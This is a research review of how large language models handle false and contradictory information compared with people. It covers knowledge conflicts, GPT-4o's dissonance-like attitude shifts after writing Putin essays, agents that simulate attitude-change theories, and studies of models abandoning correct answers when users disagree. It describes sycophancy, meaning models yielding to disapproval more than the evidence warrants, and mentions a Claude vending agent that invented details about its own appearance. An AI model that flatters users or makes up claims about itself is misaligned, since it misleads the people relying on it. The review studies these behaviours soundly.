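# Do language models react to false and contradictory information as people do?

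## The question, and how language models store and receive information

A large language model is a computer program that is trained on a large amount of human writing and produces text one short piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models often receive information that is wrong, out of date or contradictory. For example, a user may insist on a mistake, a web page may contain a hoax, or two documents may give different dates for the same event. Psychologists have long studied how people behave in similar situations. Because the models learned from human writing, they might react in much the same way, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

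Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris", and the user replies, "No, that's not right. Try again." A person who knows the answer would probably repeat it, ask what the questioner is getting at, or suspect a joke. If the questioner were an examiner, the same person might start to wonder whether Paris was right, and a third or fourth rejection might irritate them. A model can produce any of these replies as text, but it can also apologise and name Lyon, which few adults would do. The exchange therefore allows two comparisons with people, one about the answer and one about the tone. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, put questions of this kind to nine models and rejected every answer, right or wrong. They scored the replies for the language of frustration and despair, but not for whether the model kept to a correct answer.

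### What training puts into a model

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation slightly more probable. This stage produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

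Post-training turns the base model into an assistant model, the kind the public uses. Developers set up conversations between a user and an assistant, then adjust the weights again to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this as reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely.

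A reaction that looks human may come from either stage of training. An assistant model may give way to an insistent user because people in the training text often gave way, or because post-training favoured agreeable replies. Comparing the base and assistant versions of the same model is the obvious check, but outsiders can do this only when the developer releases both. Soligo and colleagues could do it for the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, but not for Google's Gemini, because they had no access to its base models.

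A model's learned knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Papers usually call this parametric knowledge ("parameters" is another word for weights) or memory. A model contains no list of facts to consult, so experimenters ask it a question with no document attached and take the reply as its learned answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, did this for 450 questions, mostly about who directed or wrote some work, before contradicting the replies. Experimenters need to repeat this step for every model because, as Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, models differ in what they have learned, and a statement that contradicts one model's knowledge may agree with another's.

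Context is the text a model has available in the current conversation. It includes the user's messages, any documents found by a search, and the model's own earlier replies. If the model answers "Paris" and the user says "No", the context contains both, and both affect the next reply.

### Two routes for a contradiction

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation. A contradiction can therefore reach the model either as text in the context or through further training, which changes the weights.

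In the exchange about France, only the context changes. If the model changes its answer to Lyon, a new conversation will still start from the same weights, and the model will most likely answer Paris again. A person who changed their answer would at least remember doing so. Some products keep notes on earlier conversations, but these notes, like documents retrieved from the web, are added to the context as text and don't change the weights.

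Developers can also change a model's weights, either by continuing pretraining on new documents or by using an editing method to replace a single fact. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although no training example had shown it doing so. Training on a statement can thus change a model's behavior as well as its answers. Xu and colleagues warn that editing can make a model's knowledge inconsistent, and that continued training can erase what the model had learned before.

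An exact human counterpart for either route would be hard to find, because a person who hears a claim in conversation also learns from it, at least a little. In a model, reading a claim in the context and learning it through training are separate. Placing a false statement in the context therefore tests something different from training on it, and a result from one experiment does not carry over to the other.

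### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Xu and colleagues sort the contradictions a model can encounter into three kinds, according to where the conflicting information is. The benchmark *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (October 2026) still relies on this division.

**Context against learned knowledge.** One of Jeripity Venkata's questions concerned an obscure film by the director Gus Trikonis. Before the question, the model received a sentence that wrongly named David Nutter as the director. Xu and colleagues give two main reasons why a document may conflict with what a model learned in training: the world has changed since training ended, or somebody has introduced misinformation. The model should follow the document in the first case, because the document is right, but not in the second. Following the document is therefore not always a mistake, and a count of how often models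 do so is hard to interpret without knowing which case the experimenters built.

Parts of a model's context can conflict with each other. For example, two retrieved articles may give different death tolls for the same earthquake. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* examines another case, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) has a stored note that contradicts its written procedure for the task. Some conflicts are not flat contradictions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) assembles 5,781 cases of six types, including misinformation, differences of date and differences of perspective. Some of these conflicts only emerge after several steps of reasoning.

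**Conflict within learned knowledge.** If the training text gave two heights for a mountain, a model may give one when asked how tall it is and the other when asked for its elevation. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) distinguishes static facts, which have one correct version, from facts that change over time and facts that depend on one's viewpoint. She expects internal conflict mainly over the last two kinds. Her group measures this conflict by how much a model's possible answers vary in meaning. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) counts only two notable earlier studies of internal conflict, compared with a large literature on conflict between learned knowledge and the context.

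The exchange about France begins as a conflict between context and learned knowledge. Once the model has answered, there is also a conflict within the context, between the model's "Paris" and the user's "No". The user offers no other city and no evidence, so a model that changes its answer here is responding only to disapproval, whereas a model that follows a false document has at least received a claim.

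### Why expect resemblance, and why doubt it

The argument that language models react as people do starts from their training text. In forum threads, some people who are contradicted concede, some refuse to change their minds, and some make up reasons for what they had already decided. Novels and diaries record panic. To predict such text well, a model must produce continuations that fit the person and the situation, so pretraining favours weights that reproduce these patterns. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. A plausible next sentence has to take account of what each of them wants and knows.

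On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, an assistant model faced with contradiction should tend to react as a person in the Assistant's position would.

But the argument predicts only that models will resemble people as they appear in writing, and writing is a selective record. Someone who hears a silly remark and ignores it leaves no text behind, and a character who breaks down makes a better story than one who calmly looks up the facts. A model could therefore have learned an exaggerated version of human behaviour even if it learned accurately from the text.

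Post-training is a second reason for doubt, because it deliberately changes how models behave, and each company does it differently. Anthropic says in *The persona selection model*, a short public version of the argument, that longer and more intensive post-training might make models less like the characters they learned in pretraining, and that the scale of post-training already grew substantially during 2025.

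A model's circumstances also differ from a person's. It has no body, so it has no racing heart or fatigue, and it often has no memory of earlier conversations, so it has no reputation to protect with a user it has met before. Its text can still sound human. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model, in charge of a small vending business, that promised to deliver to a customer in person and described its navy blazer and red tie, which did not exist. A model's report of embarrassment or exhaustion deserves similar caution when used as evidence of what produced it.

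Models also make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 despite having advanced mathematical ability. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited ability to simulate a human-like character. That seems a fair explanation of an arithmetic error, but it makes their theory harder to test, because human-like behaviour counts as support for the theory and much of the behaviour that isn't human-like is put down to poor simulation.

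### Four points of comparison

"The model reacts as people do" can mean at least four things, and a study that establishes one of them may not establish the others.

- **Direction:** the same change in the situation moves the model's answers the same way as people's.
- **Size:** the answers move by a similar amount.
- **Conditions:** the effect appears, grows and disappears in the same circumstances.
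- **Cause:** the same kind of process produces it.

An invented example shows how these can differ. Suppose people answer a quiz question correctly, a partner disagrees, and the experimenter asks again. When the partner has a good record, 25% of people change their answer. When the partner has got every earlier question wrong, only 5% do, the same as when nobody disagrees. Further experiments establish that people change their answers because they treat a reliable partner's disagreement as evidence. Three imaginary models go through the same procedure.

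| Share changing a correct answer | Nobody disagrees | Partner with a good record disagrees | Partner with a bad record disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Overreacting model | 5% | 85% | 5% |
| Undiscriminating model | 5% | 25% | 25% |
| Reciting model | 5% | 25% | 5% |

All three models match people in direction, since disagreement from a good partner raises their rate of change. The overreacting model does not match people in size, because its rate rises by 80 percentage points while the human rate rises by 20. The undiscriminating model matches the size exactly but not the conditions, because it responds the same way whatever the partner's record.

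Suppose a model matches every number in a published study's table because its training text included the study and it is reciting the results. If experimenters move the situation to a ship's crew arguing over a chart, in wording that no psychology paper has used, the model's answers no longer shift, while people's still do. Differences in cause often show up this way, under conditions that nobody had thought to try. Researchers can also look for them by examining or altering the model's internal activity. The cause of people's answers may itself be in dispute, in which case there is no settled account for the model to match.

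Real data show the same gaps. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the models replicated 73% to 81% of main effects (the influence of one factor alone) and 46% to 63% of interaction effects (where the influence of one factor depends on another). The lower rate for interactions suggests that models reproduce the direction of human effects more reliably than the conditions on which those effects depend.

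Size is a further problem. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review Cui's experiments together with a comparison covering 70 survey experiments, and report that models overestimated human effects in both. They also report that models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. This takes some of the shine off the 81%. A model that shows an effect nearly everywhere will agree with people wherever people show one too. (Both percentages are maxima and may belong to different models, and some of the human studies may simply have been too small to detect a real effect.)

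A language model's moral ratings can agree closely with people's on familiar scenarios and still diverge when the meaning of a scenario changes. Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's across 464 short scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these and changed their meaning by altering a few words or a single letter. In one scenario, somebody cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him"; the altered version says "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, from clearly wrong to about neutral, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. In another, somebody shuts an elderly neighbour out of a lift. When the neighbour was replaced with an elderly mosquito, people's ratings rose from −2.36 to 1.22 and the model's from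 −3.47 to −3.28. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger or newer models may well respond to such changes.

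## Writing against one's own view: attitude change in GPT-4o and in people

A person's own behaviour can contradict their beliefs. For example, a student who opposes higher tuition fees might spend five minutes writing arguments in favour of them. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that such an inconsistency causes an unpleasant state, which he called cognitive dissonance, and that people look for ways to relieve it, often by changing the belief. The student can't undo the writing but can decide that higher fees wouldn't be so bad.

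Psychologists often test the theory with an induced-compliance experiment, in which they get people to act against their own view and then measure that view. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a tedious job with pegs on a board, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. People paid $1 later rated the job as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's theory, $20 is enough reason to lie, but someone who lied for $1 still has a contradiction to resolve.

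Later experimenters varied choice instead of money. They had people write an essay against their own view, reminding some that they were free to refuse and simply instructing the others to write. According to *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), published studies typically find that attitudes end up closer to the essay when the writer had a choice. People who were instructed to write can attribute the essay to the instruction, so they have less reason to change their attitude.

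This makes the experiment a fairly demanding test for a language model. To match the published result, a model's attitude must shift towards the position it argued in its essay, and shift further when the prompt offered it a choice.

### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Vladimir Putin as the topic. Their first study had 150 conversations. GPT-4o wrote a positive essay about Putin in 50, a negative one in 50, and a control essay about the normal distribution (the bell curve) in 50. In the prompt for the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to take, but that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. Experiments with people commonly use the same method to steer the writer while leaving a nominal choice.

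The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They told GPT-4o not to base its answers on the earlier one and to give its "true perceptions" of Putin from its broad knowledge. It rated him from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked for each rating in a separate branch of the conversation so that one could not influence the next. They told it to disregard the essay because a model might take a request for a flattering essay as a sign that the user admires Putin, and rate him highly to please the user. The instruction should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

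GPT-4o's ratings still shifted in the direction of the essays. Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score and standardised it, so that 0 is the average across all conversations and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The average score was 1.04 after a positive essay, 0.00 after the control essay and −1.03 after a negative essay.

The essay was still in the context when GPT-4o gave its ratings, and a model tends to continue text in the same vein. Lehr and colleagues call this a context window effect. They reasoned that such an effect should not depend on choice, so they varied choice in their second study. They ran 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the same prompts as before. In the other half, the prompt told the model that it "must" write a particular essay and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist".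 They predicted that choice would make no difference, since a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent.

| Essay | Average score, no choice | Average score, choice | Shift from control, no choice | Shift from control, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.846 | 1.241 | 0.946 | 1.236 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 | – | – |
| Negative | −0.913 | −1.081 | −0.813 | −1.086 |

Choice increased the shift from 0.946 to 1.236 after a positive essay (by 0.290) and from 0.813 to 1.086 after a negative one (by 0.273). About three quarters of the shift (77% and 75%, respectively) therefore occurred without choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that a shift without choice is unusual for people and may come from the context window effect. They base their case for something more human on the remaining quarter, which appeared only with choice.

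That quarter is statistically fairly solid. Offering a choice shifted the scores by nearly the same amount for positive and negative essays, once a general rise in scores is subtracted. The control score rose by 0.105 when the prompt offered a choice, which inflates the raw difference between choice and no-choice scores for positive essays (0.395) and hides part of the difference for negative ones (0.168). The raw difference for negative essays is not significant when one uses only the numbers GPT-4o gave and leaves out its verbal answers. To check whether GPT-4o had simply written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 Putin essays for qualities such as clarity and positivity. The effect of choice hardly changed when they took these ratings into account.

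It is less clear that choice produced the difference, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. The choice prompt mentions both kinds of essay and explains why the researchers need one of them, while the no-choice prompt gives no reason and uses insistent wording. GPT-4o may have responded to the insistence or to the missing explanation. Human experiments have a similar problem, but researchers can easily rerun a model with dozens of wordings, such as a polite order or a rude offer of choice.

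The negative essays raise another doubt. Dissonance theory is about acting *against* one's view. One of the ratings that Lehr and colleagues quote as an example places Putin between "slightly bad" and "somewhat bad", and if that was GPT-4o's usual opinion, a negative essay mostly agreed with it. There would have been little dissonance to relieve, yet the negative essays moved the ratings nearly as far as the positive ones did, and choice added nearly as much. (People's views may also harden when they write in favour of them, so the result is not conclusive.)

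Lehr and colleagues stress that the effects are far larger than any in people. They measure the effects with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. Between positive and negative essays, *d* was 3.2 without choice and 4.2 with it, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But the spread here comes from one model answering the same questions repeatedly, and it is probably narrower than the spread among 150 different people. A modest shift on a seven-point scale could then produce a very large *d*, so comparing the model's effect sizes with people's is less informative than it seems.

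Lehr and colleagues conclude from the effect of choice that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self". They also write that the most likely explanation is a kind of mimicry, and that their results don't suggest consciousness or free will. The study's title changed from cognitive consistency in the preprint to cognitive dissonance in the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2025. The new title makes a stronger claim, because dissonance in the strict sense includes discomfort.

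### The dispute over authorship

Three psychologists, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), objected in the same journal that August. In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, they argue that the context window cannot be a rival explanation, because everything a model writes in a conversation depends on its context. That context includes the words "you can freely choose". Finding that they matter shows which words influence the output, but not that anything like a self is involved. Cummins and colleagues add that seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme and unintuitive ways.

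The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lehr and colleagues use "context window effect" narrowly, to mean the carry-over of a positive or negative tone, and tone alone does not obviously explain why choice matters. But Cummins and colleagues are right that ruling out this mechanism leaves many others.

Cummins and colleagues also object on empirical grounds, reporting that positive and negative essays moved GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written them. Dissonance requires a conflict between a person's view and their own act, and reading someone else's essay doesn't create one. If such an essay has the same effect as one GPT-4o wrote itself, the shift looks like a general sensitivity to the prompt's contents.

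In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they had treated the model as human, since they had written about mimicry from the start. They also present new data that, in their view, invalidate the evidence on authorship.

The arithmetic above limits how much this dispute can settle. If GPT-4o responds more strongly to its own essays, about three quarters of the shift still appears without choice. If it responds equally to anyone's essays, the extra effect of choice still needs an explanation. A more informative experiment would combine the two manipulations by giving GPT-4o either a choice or an order, then replacing its essay with another writer's before asking for the ratings. If the offer of a choice still increased the shift, the effect could hardly depend on the model having acted on that choice.

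### Thirty-nine laboratories repeat the human experiment

All of this assumes that having a choice affects how much people's attitudes change. Vaidis and colleagues tested this in the largest dissonance study to date, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They modelled it on Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, which had ten people in each condition and reported an effect size of *d* = 2.40. Two later reviews of induced-compliance studies reported average effects of 0.81 and 0.51.

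Most participants first answered a survey that included a question about raising tuition fees. At least a week later they came to a laboratory, where they read that a university committee wanted arguments in favour of an increase. (Two laboratories substituted another unpopular policy.) In the low-choice condition an experimenter told them to begin. In the high-choice condition the experimenter reminded them that the task was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group, also with high choice, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. Everyone had up to five minutes to write and then gave their opinion of the policy.

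| Average | Essay against own view, high choice | Essay against own view, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

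People who wrote an essay arguing for higher fees still opposed them, but slightly less firmly than those who wrote about something else (*d* = 0.26). Reminding people that they had a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes (*d* = −0.03), although those in the high-choice condition did feel freer. Relative to the change in the neutral group, the essay moved opinion by 0.53 points with high choice and 0.50 with low choice.

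The essay writers reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group, as Festinger would have expected. But the more uncomfortable or conflicted they had felt, the less they supported the policy afterwards, and Vaidis and colleagues found no sign that discomfort drove the change in attitude. They mention a simpler possibility, that people who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for something persuade themselves a little. This would not require dissonance, but it would not explain the discomfort.

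Several dissonance researchers disputed the result. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), a reply by members of the replication team, summarises the main objections. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that participants in the low-choice condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each participant had felt, regardless of condition. Among people who wrote against their own view, those who felt freer changed their attitudes more, as the theory predicts.

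Sleegers and colleagues reply that participants in the low-choice conditions of nine earlier studies reported feeling even more choice, and that researchers still read those results as support for the theory. They add that the reanalysis is exploratory and shows only a correlation. A student strongly opposed to higher fees may both feel less free when writing in favour of them and be harder to persuade. In the neutral group, the people who felt freer changed *less*, which the theory doesn't explain. Sleegers and colleagues concede that the findings on perceived choice justify some scepticism about their own result.

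Their list of earlier induced-compliance studies, which goes back to 1967, makes the replication harder to dismiss. Only three of those studies averaged 50 or more people per condition, and none had a preregistered plan (one that the researchers file before they analyse the data). Choice may still have a real effect in people under stricter conditions, but it is unlikely to be as large or dependable as the older studies suggest.

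### People, or the published account of people?

GPT-4o's attitude moved towards the essay, as people's did in the 39 laboratories. It also moved further when GPT-4o had a choice. The classic studies reported this effect in people, but participants in the replication did not show it, so here GPT-4o may match only the textbook account of people. Lehr and colleagues treat the human effect of choice as established. Their preprint cites the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues in support, but its main reference list does not include the replication.

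A model could have learned the published account directly. Vaidis and colleagues note that most psychology textbooks discuss cognitive dissonance, so pretraining text is likely to contain many descriptions of the effect of choice. A failed replication from 2024 had little time to influence a model tested that autumn. Lehr and colleagues also kept close to the wording of human experiments, which would make the situation easy to recognise. GPT-4o might then resemble the reciting model in the invented quiz example.

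GPT-4o could also show an effect of choice without having learned about it from psychology textbooks. If a columnist chooses to praise a politician and a press officer does so on instructions, most readers would take the columnist's praise as the better guide to what its writer thinks. A model that has learned this from ordinary writing should predict a higher rating of Putin from someone who chose to write a pro-Putin essay than from someone who was told to. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people form some of their own attitudes this way, by observing what they do and inferring what they must think. The inference is useful to a model that has to guess a character's opinions. Students who already know what they think about tuition fees need it much less, which would explain why GPT-4o shows an effect of choice and they do not.

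Hullman and colleagues reported that models often produce significant effects where people showed none, and if the replication is right, the effect of choice is an example of this problem too. The comparison is still loose. Neither Lehr's group nor the replicators gave the same task to both people and a model. The students argued for something that could cost them money, whereas nothing about Putin affects GPT-4o. The replicators also knew most of their participants' earlier views, while Lehr and colleagues inferred change by comparing separate conversations. Giving the tuition task to a model and the Putin task to a few thousand people would provide a better basis for deciding whom GPT-4o resembles.

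### Theories of attitude change built into agents

Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o a task and looked for a human pattern in its behavior. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) instead wrote psychological theories into software agents and adjusted the agents until they reproduced the classic results. Each agent is a character with an invented personality and memories, played by Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Before the character acts, the software prompts the model with a fixed series of questions and adds the answers to the context.

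For the Festinger agent, the model lists the character's attitudes and beliefs, identifies any conflict between them and the character's behaviour, and picks a way to resolve it. The agent based on Elliot Aronson's theory counts only conflicts that threaten the character's image as a moral and competent person. For the Bem agent, the model works out what kind of person the character is, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it, without looking for conflict. A minimal agent has none of these theories built in.

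One test repeated the 1959 peg experiment, with the payments raised to $5 and $200. In the control condition, the character agreed only to tell the next participant what they thought of the task. The agents then rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5, in 50 simulations per condition.

| | Small payment | Large payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
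| Festinger agent | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Aronson agent | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Bem agent | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Minimal agent | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Agents built on all three theories reproduced the main result, a higher rating after the small payment than after the large one. They also reproduced the results of two other experiments. In one, people come to prefer an item after choosing it over a similar one. In the other, people who expect to have to eat a worm mostly choose to eat it even when they no longer have to. The Bem agent, which has no step for detecting conflict or discomfort, did about as well as the others, so we cannot tell from these results which theory correctly explains the effects.

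Matyas and colleagues write that the minimal agent failed to produce any attitude change. That fits the worm experiment, where it never ate the worm, and roughly fits the choice between items, where its ratings barely moved. It fits the peg experiment less well. There, the minimal agent rated the task 0.75 points higher than control after the small payment and 0.93 points higher after the large one, and both differences are at least four times their standard error. But the small payment didn't raise its ratings more than the large one did. This looks rather like the human replication, where people moved towards what they had written whether or not they had an outside reason for writing it. The higher ratings could also just mean that the model portrays paid characters as happier.

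The theory-driven agents needed many adjustments. In early runs, some characters enjoyed the peg task as a meditation exercise, and others objected to consumer products or to the ethics of the worm experiment. The researchers then wrote into the characters' memories that the task was tedious, that $5 was very little money, or that the experimenter was trustworthy. They also told the Festinger agent that people usually rationalise what they have done. Matyas and colleagues present the results as showing that each mechanism is *sufficient* to produce the classic patterns under the right conditions. The results are not evidence that a language model has any of these mechanisms without being given them.

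The minimal agent's result counts against the simplest version of the recital explanation, in which a famous finding in the training text automatically turns up in a model's behaviour. The peg experiment is among the most famous in social psychology, and the simulation kept the pegs, the lie and the two payments, yet Gemma 2 did not reproduce the textbook pattern unaided. However, this version of Gemma 2 was small, with nine billion weights, and GPT-4o may well have learned the literature better.

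So far, the essay result appears to rest only on GPT-4o as it ran in ChatGPT in October and November 2024. In pilot work, Lehr and colleagues noticed that its ratings of Putin varied from day to day and between accounts. Later papers use the term cognitive dissonance for other things. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, report self-contradictions in several models under that heading. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims while varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed a good deal in how easily they changed their answers, but none moved much towards a claim that was clearly false. Lerman's experiment tested how models respond to outside evidence that conflicts with their answers, so it doesn't show whether writing an essay would change a newer model's view.

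## When a user disagrees: changes of answer and sycophancy

In everyday use, a contradiction usually comes from a user who says the model is wrong. If the user knows anything about the subject, the objection is evidence, so changing the answer is not necessarily a mistake. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user more than the evidence justifies, so to detect it, an experimenter needs to know how much agreement is justified.

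### What a sound reasoner would do

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and you are 70% confident in A. An adviser who gets 75% of such questions right considers it independently and says B. How confident should you now be in A?

The calculation is easiest in odds. Confidence of 70% means odds of 7 to 3 in favour of A. The adviser is right three times as often as wrong, so their disagreement divides your odds by three. That leaves 7 to 9, or about 44%. If the adviser had said A, you would have multiplied your odds by three, to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. In general, someone with confidence *c* who meets disagreement from an adviser of accuracy *a* should end up with a confidence of

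*c*(1 − *a*) / [*c*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *c*)*a*]

Agreement and disagreement carry equal weight in this example, since each changes the odds by a factor of three, or about 1.1 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). But disagreement lowers confidence by 26 percentage points, while agreement raises it by only 17.5, because confidence that starts above 50% has more room to fall than to rise. A model may therefore be reasoning well even if its confidence falls by more percentage points after disagreement than it rises after agreement.

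You should also switch to B, since 44% is below half. Here the formula implies that you should switch whenever the adviser's accuracy is higher than your own confidence. Even someone who was right at first should sometimes switch, so counting how often models abandon correct answers can overstate sycophancy unless the experimenters also know how confident the models were.

### An adviser with a stated record

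Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this situation in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B for the latitudes of cities, with two options per question, and it got about three quarters right. They then told it that another language model had answered the same question. They had invented this adviser, so they could control whether it agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and could set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Finally, they asked Gemma to answer again.

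The researchers measured confidence from the probabilities that Gemma assigned to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. This let them hide the model's first answer from it while still knowing what the answer was and how confident the model had been, which is impossible with people. In half of the trials, the model could see its first answer in the conversation. In the other half, they replaced that answer with "xx".

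The table gives the results when the adviser disagreed. The last two columns compare the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes' rule would give, so a negative number means the model's confidence fell too far.

| Model | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown | Confidence against ideal, hidden | Confidence against ideal, shown |
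|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 points | +1 point |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 points | −25 points |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

(OpenAI does not release the probabilities needed to measure the confidence of o1-preview.)

When their first answers were hidden, the models gave far too much weight to disagreement. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far as it should have. Such ratios can become very large when the ideal change is tiny, so the 30-point gap in the table is probably the safer measure, but both measures support the same conclusion.

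The confidence levels above which Gemma mostly kept its answer are easier to interpret. When the adviser was 50%, 60% or 70% accurate, Gemma mostly switched unless its own confidence was above 77%, 92% or 96% respectively. By the rule above, those thresholds should have been 50%, 60% and 70%. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than chance, yet Gemma gave it the influence that a 77%-accurate adviser would deserve. Gemma did give more accurate advisers more influence.

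Seeing its first answer, by contrast, made a model more likely to keep it. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of cases if it couldn't see the first one and in 0.7% if it could. Seeing the answer adds no information about the city, but it raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by about 21 points above the ideal.

Simple copying doesn't seem to explain this. Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases, so its response still depended on the question. They also told the model that the earlier answer had come from another language model of similar size. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was shown and 31.3% when it was hidden.

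This bears on the dispute over GPT-4o's Putin essays, where critics reported that it made no difference who had written the essay. Authorship does appear to matter for factual answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a similar result for six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. One weakness of Kumaran's test is that the prompt also told the model that the other author's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to trust the answer less whoever wrote it.

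### How people take advice

Psychologists usually study advice by asking for a numerical estimate, showing the participant somebody else's estimate, and asking again. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger did this with the dates of historical events. People moved much less than halfway towards the adviser's date, although moving halfway would have made them more accurate. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting.

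Some older experiments are closer to the two-option example. In the 1960s Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and drew twelve chips from one of them. If eight were red, the chance that the bag was the mostly red one was about 97%. People typically put it between 70% and 80%, so they adjusted their estimates in the right direction but by much too little.

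People also favour a choice once they have made it. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the choice they had just made. Models also favour their own earlier choices, and in both people and models the effect weakened when somebody else had supposedly made the choice.

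When the models couldn't see their earlier answers, they overreacted to opposing advice, which is the reverse of what people usually do. But people remember what they said a minute ago, so the trials with a visible answer are the fairer comparison. In those trials, the two Gemma models responded to opposing advice about as much as they should have, or slightly too little, because their bias towards their own answer roughly cancelled their overreaction to the advice. That is closer to how people behave, though a person would probably get there without two opposite errors. GPT-4o overreacted even when it could see its answer, so it also differs from people in ordinary conversation.

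The sizes of the effects are harder to compare, because the human experiments used dates and poker chips and asked people how confident they were, while Kumaran's group used latitudes and measured confidence from the model's probabilities. Running the latitude task on a few hundred people, with the answer visible, would be cheap and would remove much of this difficulty.

### Giving way when unsure and when certain

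People yield more readily when they are unsure. Social psychologists distinguish yielding because the other person may know better from yielding to avoid conflict. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two in seven models. They first asked each model every multiple-choice question 100 times (50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to save money). They counted a model as certain about a question if it picked the same option every time, and otherwise as more uncertain the more evenly its choices were spread.

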